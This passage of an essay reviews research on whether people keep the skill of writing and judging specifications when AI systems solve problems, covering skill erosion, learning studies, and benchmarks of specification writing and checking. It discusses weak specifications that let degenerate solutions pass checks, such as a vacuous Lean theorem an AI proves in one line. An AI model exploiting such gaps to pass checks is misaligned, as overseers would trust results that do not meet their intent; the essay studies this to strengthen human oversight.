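In one respect, the Polish study is the closest any medical study comes to specification work. In both, someone has to spot what is wrong in a complicated scene, and nobody tells them when they miss something. The decline showed up only because somebody counted. But the AI in Poland took over the skill that declined, whereas supporters of check-based safety describe people handing over the solving and keeping the judging. The Polish result applies most directly to the next step, when an AI also reads the specification and marks the clauses that look doubtful. People might then start to check only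 the marked clauses.

### The accountants who forgot a step

The closest case to specification work does not involve AI. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a study of an accounting firm in northern Europe that did the books for other companies, which included keeping track of what they owned. If a client buys a machine for €100,000, it might spread the cost over ten years in its accounts but over five for tax. After one year the two sets of figures differ by €10,000, and somebody has to record that difference, carry it forward and explain it to the tax office. With thousands of items and rules that change every year, this is tedious and easy to get wrong.

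In 2008 the firm bought software that did all of this work. The accountants entered prices and methods, and it produced finished tax reports. The firm had some idea of the risk, and made one accountant the key user, responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching everyone else. The software could show how it reached each figure, and its vendor offered training.

These precautions failed slowly because the software worked so well. Errors disappeared, and so did most of the tax office's questions, once a regular part of the job. The accountants rarely opened the explanations. One recalled tuning out during the internal training because the software already covered everything. When the tax office did ask a question, another accountant copied and sent the software's suggested answer. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports but stopped checking them. Managers saw the same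 staff getting more work done, so they encouraged but didn't require attendance at the vendor's training, and they never tested anyone's skills. Nobody was worried, and one accountant said there had been no danger because the software worked.

In 2015, after seven years, managers decided to move the whole company to a single system, which lacked the old software's function. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards. The accountants went back to spreadsheets, and for some months there seemed to be no problems. Then clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax figures. The old software had always done this, and one accountant said they hadn't really known that, or "that it is something that should be done".

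The accountants could still have calculated the differences if asked, but they no longer knew that a correct set of books had to include them. A specification for sorting has the same kind of gap if it leaves out the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input. When the head of the unit asked one of the accountants where a figure in a tax report came from, the accountant said it came from the software's report.

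The firm had to call in the software vendor's consultants to correct the accounts. The accountants then retrained themselves by studying the old program's manual and leftover files to work out what it had been doing, reading the tax law, and working through example cases in workshops that were now compulsory. By the middle of 2017 their skills were clearly improving. Their recovery depended on people outside the firm who still understood the job, and on a program whose workings they could reconstruct. If a solution is opaque, there might be no such people and no way to reconstruct how it works.

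The evidence has limits. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, who described the past from memory, and only four of them had lost the skill themselves. The researchers discovered the loss by accident while asking about automation in general, so they had no tests from before the software arrived. The accountants also wanted their software back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the work was without it. Two of them had joined at about the time the firm installed it and knew the standard cases but had never mastered the difficult ones, so some of what looks like forgetting is skill they never learned.

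The case also bears on the hope that AI systems will keep people informed by explaining their solutions well. The accountants could read explanations at any time in a program that worked perfectly, but hardly any of them did. The researchers think the explanations may have encouraged people to rely on the software, because they could always read them later. Mathematicians may be more curious about a theorem than accountants are about depreciation, but the specification for a port's schedule, like depreciation, is unlikely to make people curious enough to read an explanation.

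In one respect, the comparison makes the case against check-based safety look stronger than it is. The software made no mistakes, and the damage came when the firm removed it. A company that keeps its AI is not harmed by forgetting a requirement as long as the AI still meets it. The danger comes when people have to write a specification for a new system and no longer know that the requirement exists.

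### Programmers and other office workers

Evidence about experienced programmers is thinner. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that AI is degrading software engineers' abilities, but the Anthropic trial behind that claim tested how much engineers learned from an unfamiliar task. Someone can fail to learn a new skill without losing an old one. The evidence of loss is mostly programmers' own reports, like that of an Anthropic engineer who admitted to getting rusty and didn't mind.

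*The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2025 survey of a wider range of office workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon. People said that generative AI made their work feel easier. They were leaving the problem-solving to the system and spending their own effort on collecting and combining its answers. The survey shows that their habits had changed, or that they believed so, but it can't show that they would now do worse without the AI, because nobody tested them.

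Worry is an even weaker guide to whether skills have faded. In a survey of American health workers cited by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. They may be right, but the accountants had lost skills without worrying at all, and the pilots overestimated their own abilities. Finding out whether programmers are losing the ability to spot bad specifications will require testing them on some.

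### Doing a task and judging it

Most of these researchers measured whether people could still do a task, such as landing an aircraft or completing a tax report. The argument about specifications concerns people who stop doing a task but still judge what would count as doing it properly, and nobody in these studies was in quite that position.

Judgement didn't hold up well in the studies that touched on it. The pilots steered competently while losing track of where they were, and the accountants forgot what a complete set of books contained. But in both cases the machine had also taken over the judging. The flight computer tracked the aircraft's position, and the accounting software applied the tax rules. So the studies give good reason to expect that people who stop judging get worse at it, but they don't show that people who stop only solving get worse at judging.

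People may not use the time that machine solving frees to write better specifications. In aviation, one stated purpose of automation was to free pilots to follow the progress of the flight. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots in their study about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating, compared with 5% when it wasn't. At the accounting firm, one employee suggested using the time saved to understand the subject more deeply, but the firm put it into other work.

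Some people used the freed attention well, and they seem to have kept more of the skill. Pilots whose minds wandered less made fewer navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. The accounting firm suffered when its key user left, because that one person still knew the rules after years of using the same software as everyone else. Neither case is strong evidence, because some pilots may simply be more attentive in general and nobody tested the key user. But both suggest that people can keep their judgement without doing the work by hand, as long as they keep following what the machine is doing and why.

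That is some comfort for people who use machines they can follow. A pilot can compare the flight computer's route with the chart, and an accountant can look up the rule behind a figure. People can't check an opaque solution this way. They can still run the program and look at the output, as the IBM developer did, but we can't tell from these studies whether that would keep an expert's judgement sharp for twenty years, because the pilots and accountants could look up what their machines were doing. The Polish doctors couldn't see how the detector chose which spots to mark, but the study followed them for only about three months after it arrived.

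## Whether people still acquire the skill

Unlike the pilots, doctors and accountants, someone who starts work in 2030 may never have done the machine's part of the job. Researchers can study such newcomers more rigorously than experts, because they can randomly assign people to learn with or without a machine and then test them.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before, although more than half had been programming for seven years or longer. Everyone got the same instructions, could search the web, and had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and writing a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Half of them, chosen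 at random, also had an AI assistant that would write complete, correct code on request.

Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Shen and Tamkin list four skills that such a quiz could test: debugging, reading code, writing code and understanding the concepts behind a library. They left out writing code, because anyone can fix a syntax error with a quick search, and focused on the skills people need to supervise AI-written code.

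The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. If AI use had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. Anthropic, which ran the study, gives a slightly wider gap in its summary, with averages of 50% for the AI users and 67% for the others. The gap was widest on debugging and narrowest on reading code. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could easily have been chance.

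Shen and Tamkin think the debugging gap comes from the errors people ran into. The median programmer hit one error with AI and three without it. Some of these errors teach a lot about Trio. If you leave out a required "await", for instance, the function never runs and Python prints a warning, and you have to learn how Trio works to see why. The explanation is plausible, though the experiment didn't test it separately. If it is right, the AI users missed the lesson because their code worked, which is awkward for check-based safety because that approach is meant to produce solutions that work the first time.

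The quiz tested knowledge of solutions, and someone who failed it could still specify that a timer must print once a second. But one quiz topic suggests how ignorance of solutions might make a specification worse. When one of several concurrent Trio tasks fails, Trio cancels the others unless the program handles the failure. Someone who doesn't know this may specify a function that fetches a thousand records and not think to say what should happen to the other 999 when one is missing.

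Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote their own code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
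| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two people with the highest average score worked in almost the same way as the four who had the assistant write everything, but the two then asked questions about the code it gave them. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no difference to scores. The people who scored lowest had the assistant do their checking, and they were also the slowest.

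These groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Curious people might have scored well however they used it, and Anthropic says the analysis doesn't show that the way people used AI caused their scores. The session took about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks, so we don't know if the gap would last a month. The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect that agents, which do far more without being asked, would leave people knowing even less.

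Half of the 24 people in the table used the assistant in ways associated with low scores, although they knew a quiz was coming. We also can't assume that newcomers will choose the slow way when told to. In the first trial run, 35% of the people who had agreed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a sterner warning. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to a platform where they could watch people's screens.

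### Answers and hints at school

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared different kinds of AI help in a larger experiment, with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. Another practised with GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's material.

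*Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes an experiment in which students practiced with or without AI and then all took an exam without it. During practice, GPT Base users did 48% better than the control group, which had no AI, and GPT Tutor users did 127% better. On the exam, GPT Base users did 17% worse than the control group, and GPT Tutor users scored about the same.

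Hints avoided the harm, but very large gains in practice scores led to no improvement on the exam. Someone who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both tools taught mathematics and that GPT Tutor taught it extremely well.

PsyPost reports that GPT Base's answers were right only 51% of the time and that students copied them. In check-based safety, by contrast, an opaque solution has to pass a reliable check, so a learner who copied it would at least be copying something correct. Some of the harm in Turkey may have come from practising mistakes. But wrong answers can't explain all of it if Shen and Tamkin's result holds up, because their assistant could supply correct code and people still learned less. The teachers' input may also have made GPT Tutor more accurate, so comparing it with GPT Base doesn't isolate the effect of giving hints.

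People can learn from a machine's explanations. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people problems in algebra or statistics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group with no help, and it did about as well as the tutor group. But algebra is well understood, so any competent teacher could have checked those explanations, whereas nobody could check an explanation of a proof that no person understands.

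The Turkish students who used AI, even the high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over six months and gave them four mathematical problems each time. By the third survey almost everyone used AI every day, up from about half. On the hardest problem, which involved finding the best plan under several constraints, 47.8% of answers were right, but the share of people who believed their solution was correct was about 35 points higher.

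The study can't show that a generation is losing its judgement. Accuracy was lower on the harder problems, as it would be in any class, but the study doesn't show that it fell over the six months. Hümmer and colleagues recorded what people said about their habits and confidence and whether their answers were right, but never tested them without AI. The surveys had between 21 and 36 volunteers and no control group. The confidence questions went only to people who had used ChatGPT on the problem, so the two figures may come from slightly different groups. The study is some evidence that people can't easily tell when an AI-assisted answer is wrong, but hardly any evidence about what they were learning.

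### Go players after AlphaGo

The best evidence on the other side comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Professionals may not use computers during matches, so if they play better after studying with a machine, they have learned something.

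Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean Go professionals made between 2014 and early 2020. For each move, they used Leela Zero, a program far stronger than any person, to find the move it would have played and to estimate the player's chance of winning after its move and after the professional's. On average, the chance was about 3.5 percentage points lower after the professional's move. Researchers can use this measure to grade a move regardless of who won the game, even if the move was played years before the program existed.

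Professional Go players got two different kinds of help from machines, about a year and a half apart. At first they had only AlphaGo's moves, from its matches and from 50 games against itself that DeepMind published in 2017. Players argued at length about the purpose of the strange moves, and their own play hardly improved. Then in October 2017 Leela Zero came out as free software, and people built study tools on it. A player could enter any position and see the moves the program was considering, the chance of winning after each one, and how the program expected the game to continue. Players could also try a move of their own and see how it changed their chance of winning. The gap then began to narrow markedly.

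Players might have been improving at that point anyway, so Shin and colleagues compared them with players doing military service in South Korea. Men serve for 18 to 24 months, and professionals in the army had neither the time nor the computer to study with Leela Zero. The players who were serving showed no lasting improvement. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, a longer, earlier version of the work, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) found that after the tools came out, the gap narrowed by 0.278 points more for players who had access than for those who didn't. Between AlphaGo's victory and the arrival of the tools, the figure was 0.076, which was not distinguishable from zero. They also tested whether army life alone makes people play worse, using players who served before AlphaGo existed, and found no significant effect.

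Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found the same thing in a wider group of 1,241 professionals from several countries. Over the first thirty moves of a game, the gap between the players' moves and the program's best ones shrank by about 30%. Players more often chose the move the program rated best, and they made fewer serious errors. The improvement was larger among players under 27 and among weaker players.

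Choi and colleagues estimate that players first had a program strong enough to study with in February 2017, when an earlier program called Leela reached that level. That is eight months before the date Shin and colleagues use, so players had Leela for part of the period when they supposedly had only AlphaGo's moves. But Choi and colleagues estimate that the gain was only about 0.2 points in the first quarter and grew from there, so the two accounts are reasonably consistent.

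The improvement seems to have come much more from exploring with the tools than from seeing winning moves. We can't tell which part of the tools caused it, because players got the program's evaluations, its expected continuations and an unlimited supply of positions, including ones from games they had just lost, all at once.

Shin and colleagues say the tools revealed the AI's "reasoning processes", which seems overstated, because a player sees a percentage and a likely sequence of moves. Nobody can say how the network arrives at the percentage, and Choi and colleagues point out that such programs can show whether a choice is good but don't yet explain why. Professionals learned from the machine without anyone explaining its choices, because they could use it to check any move they liked. This is the strongest reason in these studies to hope that people could learn from opaque solutions.

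The Go result doesn't carry over easily to specifications, though. The players were professionals who had already spent years learning the game from other people, whereas the main concern here is newcomers. They also kept practicing, because every tournament required them to find their own moves without help, with prize money at stake.

The Go players improved only in the opening, roughly each player's first 50 moves. Shin and colleagues suggest that later positions vary so much between games that little of what players learn from one game helps in another. Writing the specification for a new power grid is probably more like playing the middle of a game than the opening.

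The largest difference is that nobody has to write a specification for Go, because the rules already define winning. Leela Zero evaluates every move against that definition. Specification writers have no such evaluator, because a specification has to be judged against what people wanted.

If specification writers all learn from the same few models, they may also come to overlook the same clauses, and a colleague's review would then catch much less. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied professional Go from 2003 to 2021 and conclude that AI advanced knowledge while reducing diversity.

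### What a learner can do with an answer

Learners in these studies could see only the answers, see them with an explanation, or probe them by asking what would happen if something changed. Which of these they did seems to matter more than whether they used a machine.

People who saw only answers learned the least. AlphaGo's published games barely changed how professionals played, and the programmers who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. Most of the GPT Base users' trouble probably has the same cause, since they could have asked for explanations but copied the answers instead. Explanations helped the algebra learners and, less certainly, three of the programmers. But explanations help only people who read them, and the accountants hardly ever did, though they had one for every figure. Go professionals improved when they could probe the machine, even though they were already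 among the best players alive. No study here compared answers, explanations and probing on the same people, so this ranking is a reasonable guess.

An opaque solution by itself gives an answer without an explanation. A newcomer who writes a specification, sees the check pass and moves on is like a Go player looking at one of AlphaGo's moves in 2016, though the Go player at least knew what the move was for.

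The newcomer may still be able to probe the machine that produced the solution. Suppose a student writes the faulty specification for sorting, which requires only that the output be in order. If she asks for a program, she will probably get a good one and learn nothing. If she asks for the program that does the least work while meeting her specification, she gets one that always returns an empty list, and sees at once that a clause is missing. If her first repair lets through a program that drops duplicates, she can catch that the same way. Neither check requires her to read code. This is close to what the Go players did when they tried a move to see its consequences.

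A power grid is a harder case, because a design that does the bare minimum to satisfy its specification might look sensible to somebody who has never studied how grids fail. So probing could probably teach newcomers a good deal about writing specifications in general, such as how often a clause is missing and what sort of clause it tends to be, but it is much less clear that probing could teach them enough about grids.

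### An experiment nobody here has run

None of the studies reported here trains people on opaque solutions and then tests the specifications they write. The Go studies measured moves, Bastani and colleagues measured exam answers, and Shen and Tamkin measured knowledge of a programming library. These measures test how well people solve problems or understand solutions.

The missing experiment wouldn't be very hard to run. Researchers could take 400 students who have finished a first programming course but have never written a formal specification, and randomly divide them into four groups. Every week for a term, all the students would write specifications for the same small problems, such as booking rooms or issuing refunds. In three of the groups, an AI would then supply a program, and a checker would confirm that it meets the student's specification.

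- Some students see only that the check passed and what the program outputs.
- Some also get the code and an explanation of it.
- Some don't see the code but can ask for other programs that meet the same specification, including the most perverse one.
- The rest write the programs themselves.

A student could understand programs this small, so they wouldn't really be opaque. Hiding the code imitates opacity well enough.

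At the end of term, and again six months later, the students would work without AI on problems from a field they haven't practised, such as clinic appointments. They would write specifications and look for faults in other people's. The researchers would delete a clause from only some of those, so that students couldn't score well by objecting to everything. Experts would list the necessary clauses for each problem in advance, and a program would search for absurd solutions that satisfy each student's specification. The students would also rate their confidence, since the learners in Turkey and the pilots both overrated themselves.

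If people can learn to state problems without understanding solutions, the students who saw only outputs should do as well as those who wrote the programs. If the five-step argument is right, the output-only students should miss more clauses, and the gap should be widest on the unfamiliar problems. If the lesson from Go applies here, the students who could ask for perverse programs should do about as well as those who wrote programs by hand, and might do better.

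Writing a program takes longer than reading that a machine's solution passed, so the researchers would have to give every group either the same hours or the same number of problems. Equal hours seems fairer, because a university has to decide how students spend a fixed amount of time. The students who don't write programs would then practise on many more specifications, which is the advantage optimists expect machines to give them.

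With 100 students in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two groups. Shen and Tamkin found a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, but they tested people within minutes, on what they had just practised. A gap in specification writing, measured months later and in a new field, would probably be smaller.

One term is still a short time. The people who vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis had spent years on the subject, and no experiment on students can reproduce that experience. Students who fell behind might catch up over ten years of writing specifications at work, as long as they got feedback when a specification was wrong.

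## How well people and machines write and check specifications

Nobody has run an experiment on whether people lose the skill of writing specifications when they never understand the machine's solutions, but researchers have tested how well people judge specifications today. People are rather bad at it, including some who work with specifications for a living, so it isn't clear how much skill there is to lose.

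### People who approve too much

Engineers often claim that a formal specification lets people see what a robot will do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence and found 25 papers from the previous decade that made this claim for one family of specification languages. None of the papers included a test of the claim on people other than their own authors.

Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work on formal specifications. The test used a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which blue agents had to reach a flag, bring it home and keep away from any red agents, which never moved. Each participant saw a starting position and a set of constraints on where the blue agents could be and when, and had to decide whether every route that obeyed the constraints would win. The constraints could be impossible to satisfy,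 or they could allow a route on which blue loses. For instance, constraints that required blue to reach the flag but not to return home would allow a loss.

Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications in the pool were sound, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have averaged about 50%.

Most of the errors came from specifications that allowed blue to lose. People got more of these wrong than right, though they did well on the sound ones. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped once they found a winning route instead of looking for a losing one. This mistake is especially serious for check-based safety, because the checker won't catch a weak specification that a reviewer has approved.

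Participants were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The 13 who knew formal methods well tended to score somewhat higher, but they were very confident throughout, and their confidence did not indicate which answers were correct.

It's unclear how much training would help. Siu and colleagues point to earlier experiments by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. Years of experience predicted how well they interpreted a specification, and the type of training mattered less. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Siu and colleagues suggest that the usual courses teach people to construct rules, and that reviewers may need to be trained like auditors, who look for ways to break the rules.

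A later experiment at the same laboratory let people steer an agent around a grid to find out which routes a specification allowed. This resembles the probing that seems to have helped professional Go players. Some participants also got automatic feedback on their routes. Accuracy averaged 65%, and neither group did significantly better than people who simply answered the questions. Exploring a specification evidently isn't enough by itself to teach people to judge it. Probing may still work if an AI searches for the worst route and shows it to people, because these participants had to think of the losing routes themselves.

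### The missing "always"

The research in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a talk about robot planning. The speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to linear temporal logic, which engineers use to describe how a system may behave over time. Two of the future researchers noticed, but nobody else in the audience seemed to, even though the audience knew something about the logic.

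The logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate short English sentences into the logic and short formulas into English. They tested a class of 57 students, then 29 researchers who had some experience with the logic, most of whom worked in formal methods, and then 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud.

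| Group | Wrong when writing the logic | Wrong when reading it into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was to leave out an "always". Suppose the requirement is that whenever a locomotive's engine is on, its headlight will be on then or later. Without the "always", the formula applies only if the engine is on at the first moment. A locomotive that starts with its engine off satisfies it, even if the engine later runs and the headlight never comes on. As in the sorting example, the formula looks like the requirement but is much too weak.

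*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice tool based on these mistakes. Each wrong answer in its multiple-choice questions matches a known misconception, so the tool can tell learners what they have misunderstood and give them more questions of that kind. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong, with the missing "always" again the most common error. The tool is promising, but the paper doesn't report whether people improved with practice, so it isn't evidence that training works.

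If the researchers in Greenman's study did only as well as the students, they would get nearly half of their formulas wrong instead of just over a quarter. That would be a serious loss, but the gap may overstate the value of the researchers' experience, because Greenman and colleagues reworded some confusing questions before the researchers saw them.

These tests also leave out most of specification expertise. Participants received a finished requirement in plain English and had to translate it into or out of a notation, or judge it against a game with known rules. Nobody had to choose a problem or work out what a client really wanted. Participants also worked alone and fairly quickly, whereas several experts had two years to find fault with the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The results do show that having one expert read and approve a specification is already an unreliable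 check, even if nobody's skill fades.

### A problem solved on a technicality

Mathematicians make the same kind of mistake, sometimes because of the proof assistant's conventions. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. This means no natural numbers *a* and *b* satisfy *a* − *b* < 0. A theorem that assumes *a* − *b* < 0 is therefore true whatever it concludes, and an AI can prove it in one line.

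Other errors are in the mathematics. In 1996 Paul Erdős and three colleagues asked whether every sufficiently large whole number can be made by adding powers of a few starting numbers, using each power at most once. The starting numbers are whole numbers no smaller than 3. If they are 3, 4 and 7, the available powers are 3, 9, 27 and so on; 4, 16, 64 and so on; and 7, 49, 343 and so on. The starting numbers must not share a common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of it. They must also be small enough that subtracting 1 from each and adding the reciprocals gives at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

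In two later papers Erdős seems to have also allowed zeroth powers, though it isn't certain he meant to. Each starting number then contributes an extra 1, so the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, and the question becomes easy.

1. Go through the list from the smallest number up. Suppose the numbers so far add up to S, and you can make every whole number up to S from them. If the next number, *x*, is at most S + 1, you can now make every whole number up to S + *x* without a gap.
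2. The powers of 3 below *x*, including the 1, add up to at least (*x* − 1)/2. The powers of 4 add up to at least (*x* − 1)/3, and the powers of 7 to at least (*x* − 1)/6.
3. Together they add up to at least *x* − 1, because the three fractions sum to 1. So *x* is never more than S + 1, and you can make every whole number.

Without the 1s you can't even make 1 or 2, and the argument never gets started.

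In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, on a Lean version of the question that allowed the 1s. It found a proof within hours, which at first looked like the solution to a problem open for decades. Tao then pointed out that two of the three papers had dropped an assumption, and that without it the question followed from a known result. Apparently nobody had noticed this in almost thirty years.

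People worked out what had happened because the proof was short and readable. If Aristotle had returned millions of lines of Lean, they would have learned that the answer was yes, and they might have kept believing that this answered the 1996 question.

Tao and the maintainers of Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean, warn that statements without proofs are prone to errors. When mathematicians formalise a theorem together with its proof, the proof tests the statement. If they left out a hypothesis that the argument needs, some step fails, and if they defined something badly, simple facts about it turn out to be false. An open problem has no proof, so people can only check the statement by reading it and trying simple cases.

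AI provers now offer another way to test a statement, since they tend to quickly find an easy proof or counterexample if one exists. That makes them very good at exposing bad statements, provided that somebody finds an easy proof suspicious. They won't help with a statement that is wrong but still hard to prove or disprove.

Bad specifications are common in software too. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team behind one benchmark of verified programs read its specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were poor translations of the original task.

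### Agents that write their own specifications

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether machines could write specifications instead of people. It used 500 real bug reports from Python projects, each with a known correct fix and human-written tests. AI agents turned each report into a formal specification, and other agents looked for flaws in it. Some tried to write a faulty program that still met the specification, and others looked for correct behaviour that the specification ruled out.

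In one report, the plotting library Matplotlib was cutting off parts of histograms because it calculated the plot's edges from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's bounding box, and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a box that was far too large would pass.

Ma and colleagues then gave the bug reports to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Without help, it fixed 85.0% of the bugs, as judged by hidden tests. When told to first write its own specification and then prove that its fix met that specification, it fixed between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verification language. When given the correct specification, it fixed between 94.0% and 96.2%. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but an agent given only that information fixed 88.2%, so the specification itself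 added about seven points.

The model could write the code and the proof but struggled with the specification. When Ma and colleagues asked it to write specifications from the bug reports alone, AI auditors passed only 56% of them. The model usually described each function correctly but covered too few functions. A fix often involves several parts of a program, and the specification placed no requirements on some of them.

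The correct specifications came from agents that could see the known fix, while Opus 4.8 had to write its own without seeing any solution. The first set of agents also had the tests and revised their specifications until every audit passed, so we can't credit the improvement to the solution alone. The comparison therefore gives only limited support to the claim that solutions help people state problems, and it tested only machines.

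Even when the model's fix passed the hidden tests, about half of the specifications it had written for itself failed the audit. In those cases, the model repaired the bug but wrote a specification that a bad repair could also have satisfied. Someone who judged the specifications only by whether the software worked would have missed these flaws.

The hidden tests weren't very good specifications either. The model's unaided fixes passed them 85.0% of the time, but the share fell to 58.2% when an auditor searched for inputs on which those fixes behaved differently from the known ones. When Ma and colleagues gave the model a specification in carefully structured English, its fixes passed the tests 97.8% of the time, but only 80.0% survived the audit. With a formal specification, by contrast, almost all the fixes that passed the tests could also be proved correct against the specification.

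### Contest problems

Opus 4.8 is no longer the newest model, so findings about its failures may soon be out of date. Other tests cover more models but use smaller problems. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing formal specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. A specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs and reject everything else. Suppose the task is to find the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. A specification that requires only that the number occur at the reported place would wrongly accept the position of the last 20 when the program searches for 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30.

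Codeforces lets contestants "hack" each other by submitting inputs designed to break a rival's program. Agarwal and colleagues used these inputs, along with the official tests, to try to break the models' specifications. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of them right, GPT-5.3-Codex got 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 got 51.1%, and three open models got between 21% and 26%. GPT-5.3-Codex often wrote specifications that were too weak, as did the students who left out "always". It would have scored 76.6% if the tests had checked only that specifications accepted what they should.

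Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it couldn't specify correctly. Of the 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification, it could write a correct Python program for 153. This gives some reason to doubt that solving problems teaches people to specify them, though a language model doesn't learn from solving a problem as a student does.

Models can be trained to write better specifications. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuxSpec*, wrote each specification in two forms, one suited to proofs and one that a computer can run, along with a theorem that the two agree. This made it practical to grade specifications on test cases and reward a model for good ones. Training raised the share of 300 programming puzzles that a fairly small open model got right on the first attempt from 4.5% to 65.7%, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5,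 the best of the large commercial models. These results make it unwise to assume that machines will stay bad at writing specifications.

A member of the team also reviewed the 300 puzzles by hand and found errors in 21, although the AI-written reference specifications had already passed test cases and AI judges. In nine cases both forms of the specification contained the same misunderstanding, so the theorem that they agreed was true but did not expose the mistake. In a separate sample of 100 specifications written by the trained models and accepted by the automatic checks, reviewers confirmed 90.

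Informed people still catch mistakes that several layers of automatic checking miss. This is weak evidence against the view that machines can already replace people in writing specifications. On short, well-posed puzzles, a good model with test cases probably writes better specifications than most people would, judging by how people do with a short temporal formula. On real bug reports, it got just over half right, and nobody has measured how well models specify anything as large as a power grid.

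### Reading without knowing the request

Machines can both write and check specifications. The obvious way to check one is to ask a model whether it matches the request, but the model tends to agree too readily. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49.

Amster and colleagues blame the request. If a model knows that somebody wanted a sorted list, it tends to read sorting into the specification, whatever the specification says. Their tool, claimcheck, splits the work between two models:

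1. One model receives the specification but not the request, and restates in plain English what the specification guarantees.
2. Another model compares that restatement with the request and reports any difference in meaning. It never sees the specification.

In one example, the request was to remove the front element of a list. The first model restated the specification as requiring "all elements except the last one", and the second detected that the program would remove an element from the wrong end.

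Amster and colleagues tried this on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. Some pairs were faulty because someone had deliberately damaged the request or the specification. About a third were harmless rewrites, so a judge couldn't do well just by spotting edits. Each score was the average of the share of good specifications accepted and the share of faulty ones caught, so random guessing would score about 50%. A single model that saw both the request and the specification scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, and claimcheck scored between 87.9% and 93.1%. When the model writing the restatement could also see the request, the share of faulty specifications that claimcheck caught fell by six to nine points.

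Restating the specification first added little when the judge was a stronger model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored over 91% in every language by looking at both texts directly. The specifications were also short, each a single theorem or the contract for a single small program. A model that can consider a whole specification at once may not need this kind of help, but it might need it for a specification that runs to thousands of lines.

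### Where the answer key comes from

All these scores depend on somebody knowing the right answer. If a machine's specification is checked against another specification, somebody must judge whether that one is correct. If another machine checks it, somebody must know that the machine judges well. This *regress* has to stop somewhere, and in every one of these tests it stops at something people made.

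| Test | What the machine did | Human work behind the grading |
|---|---|---|
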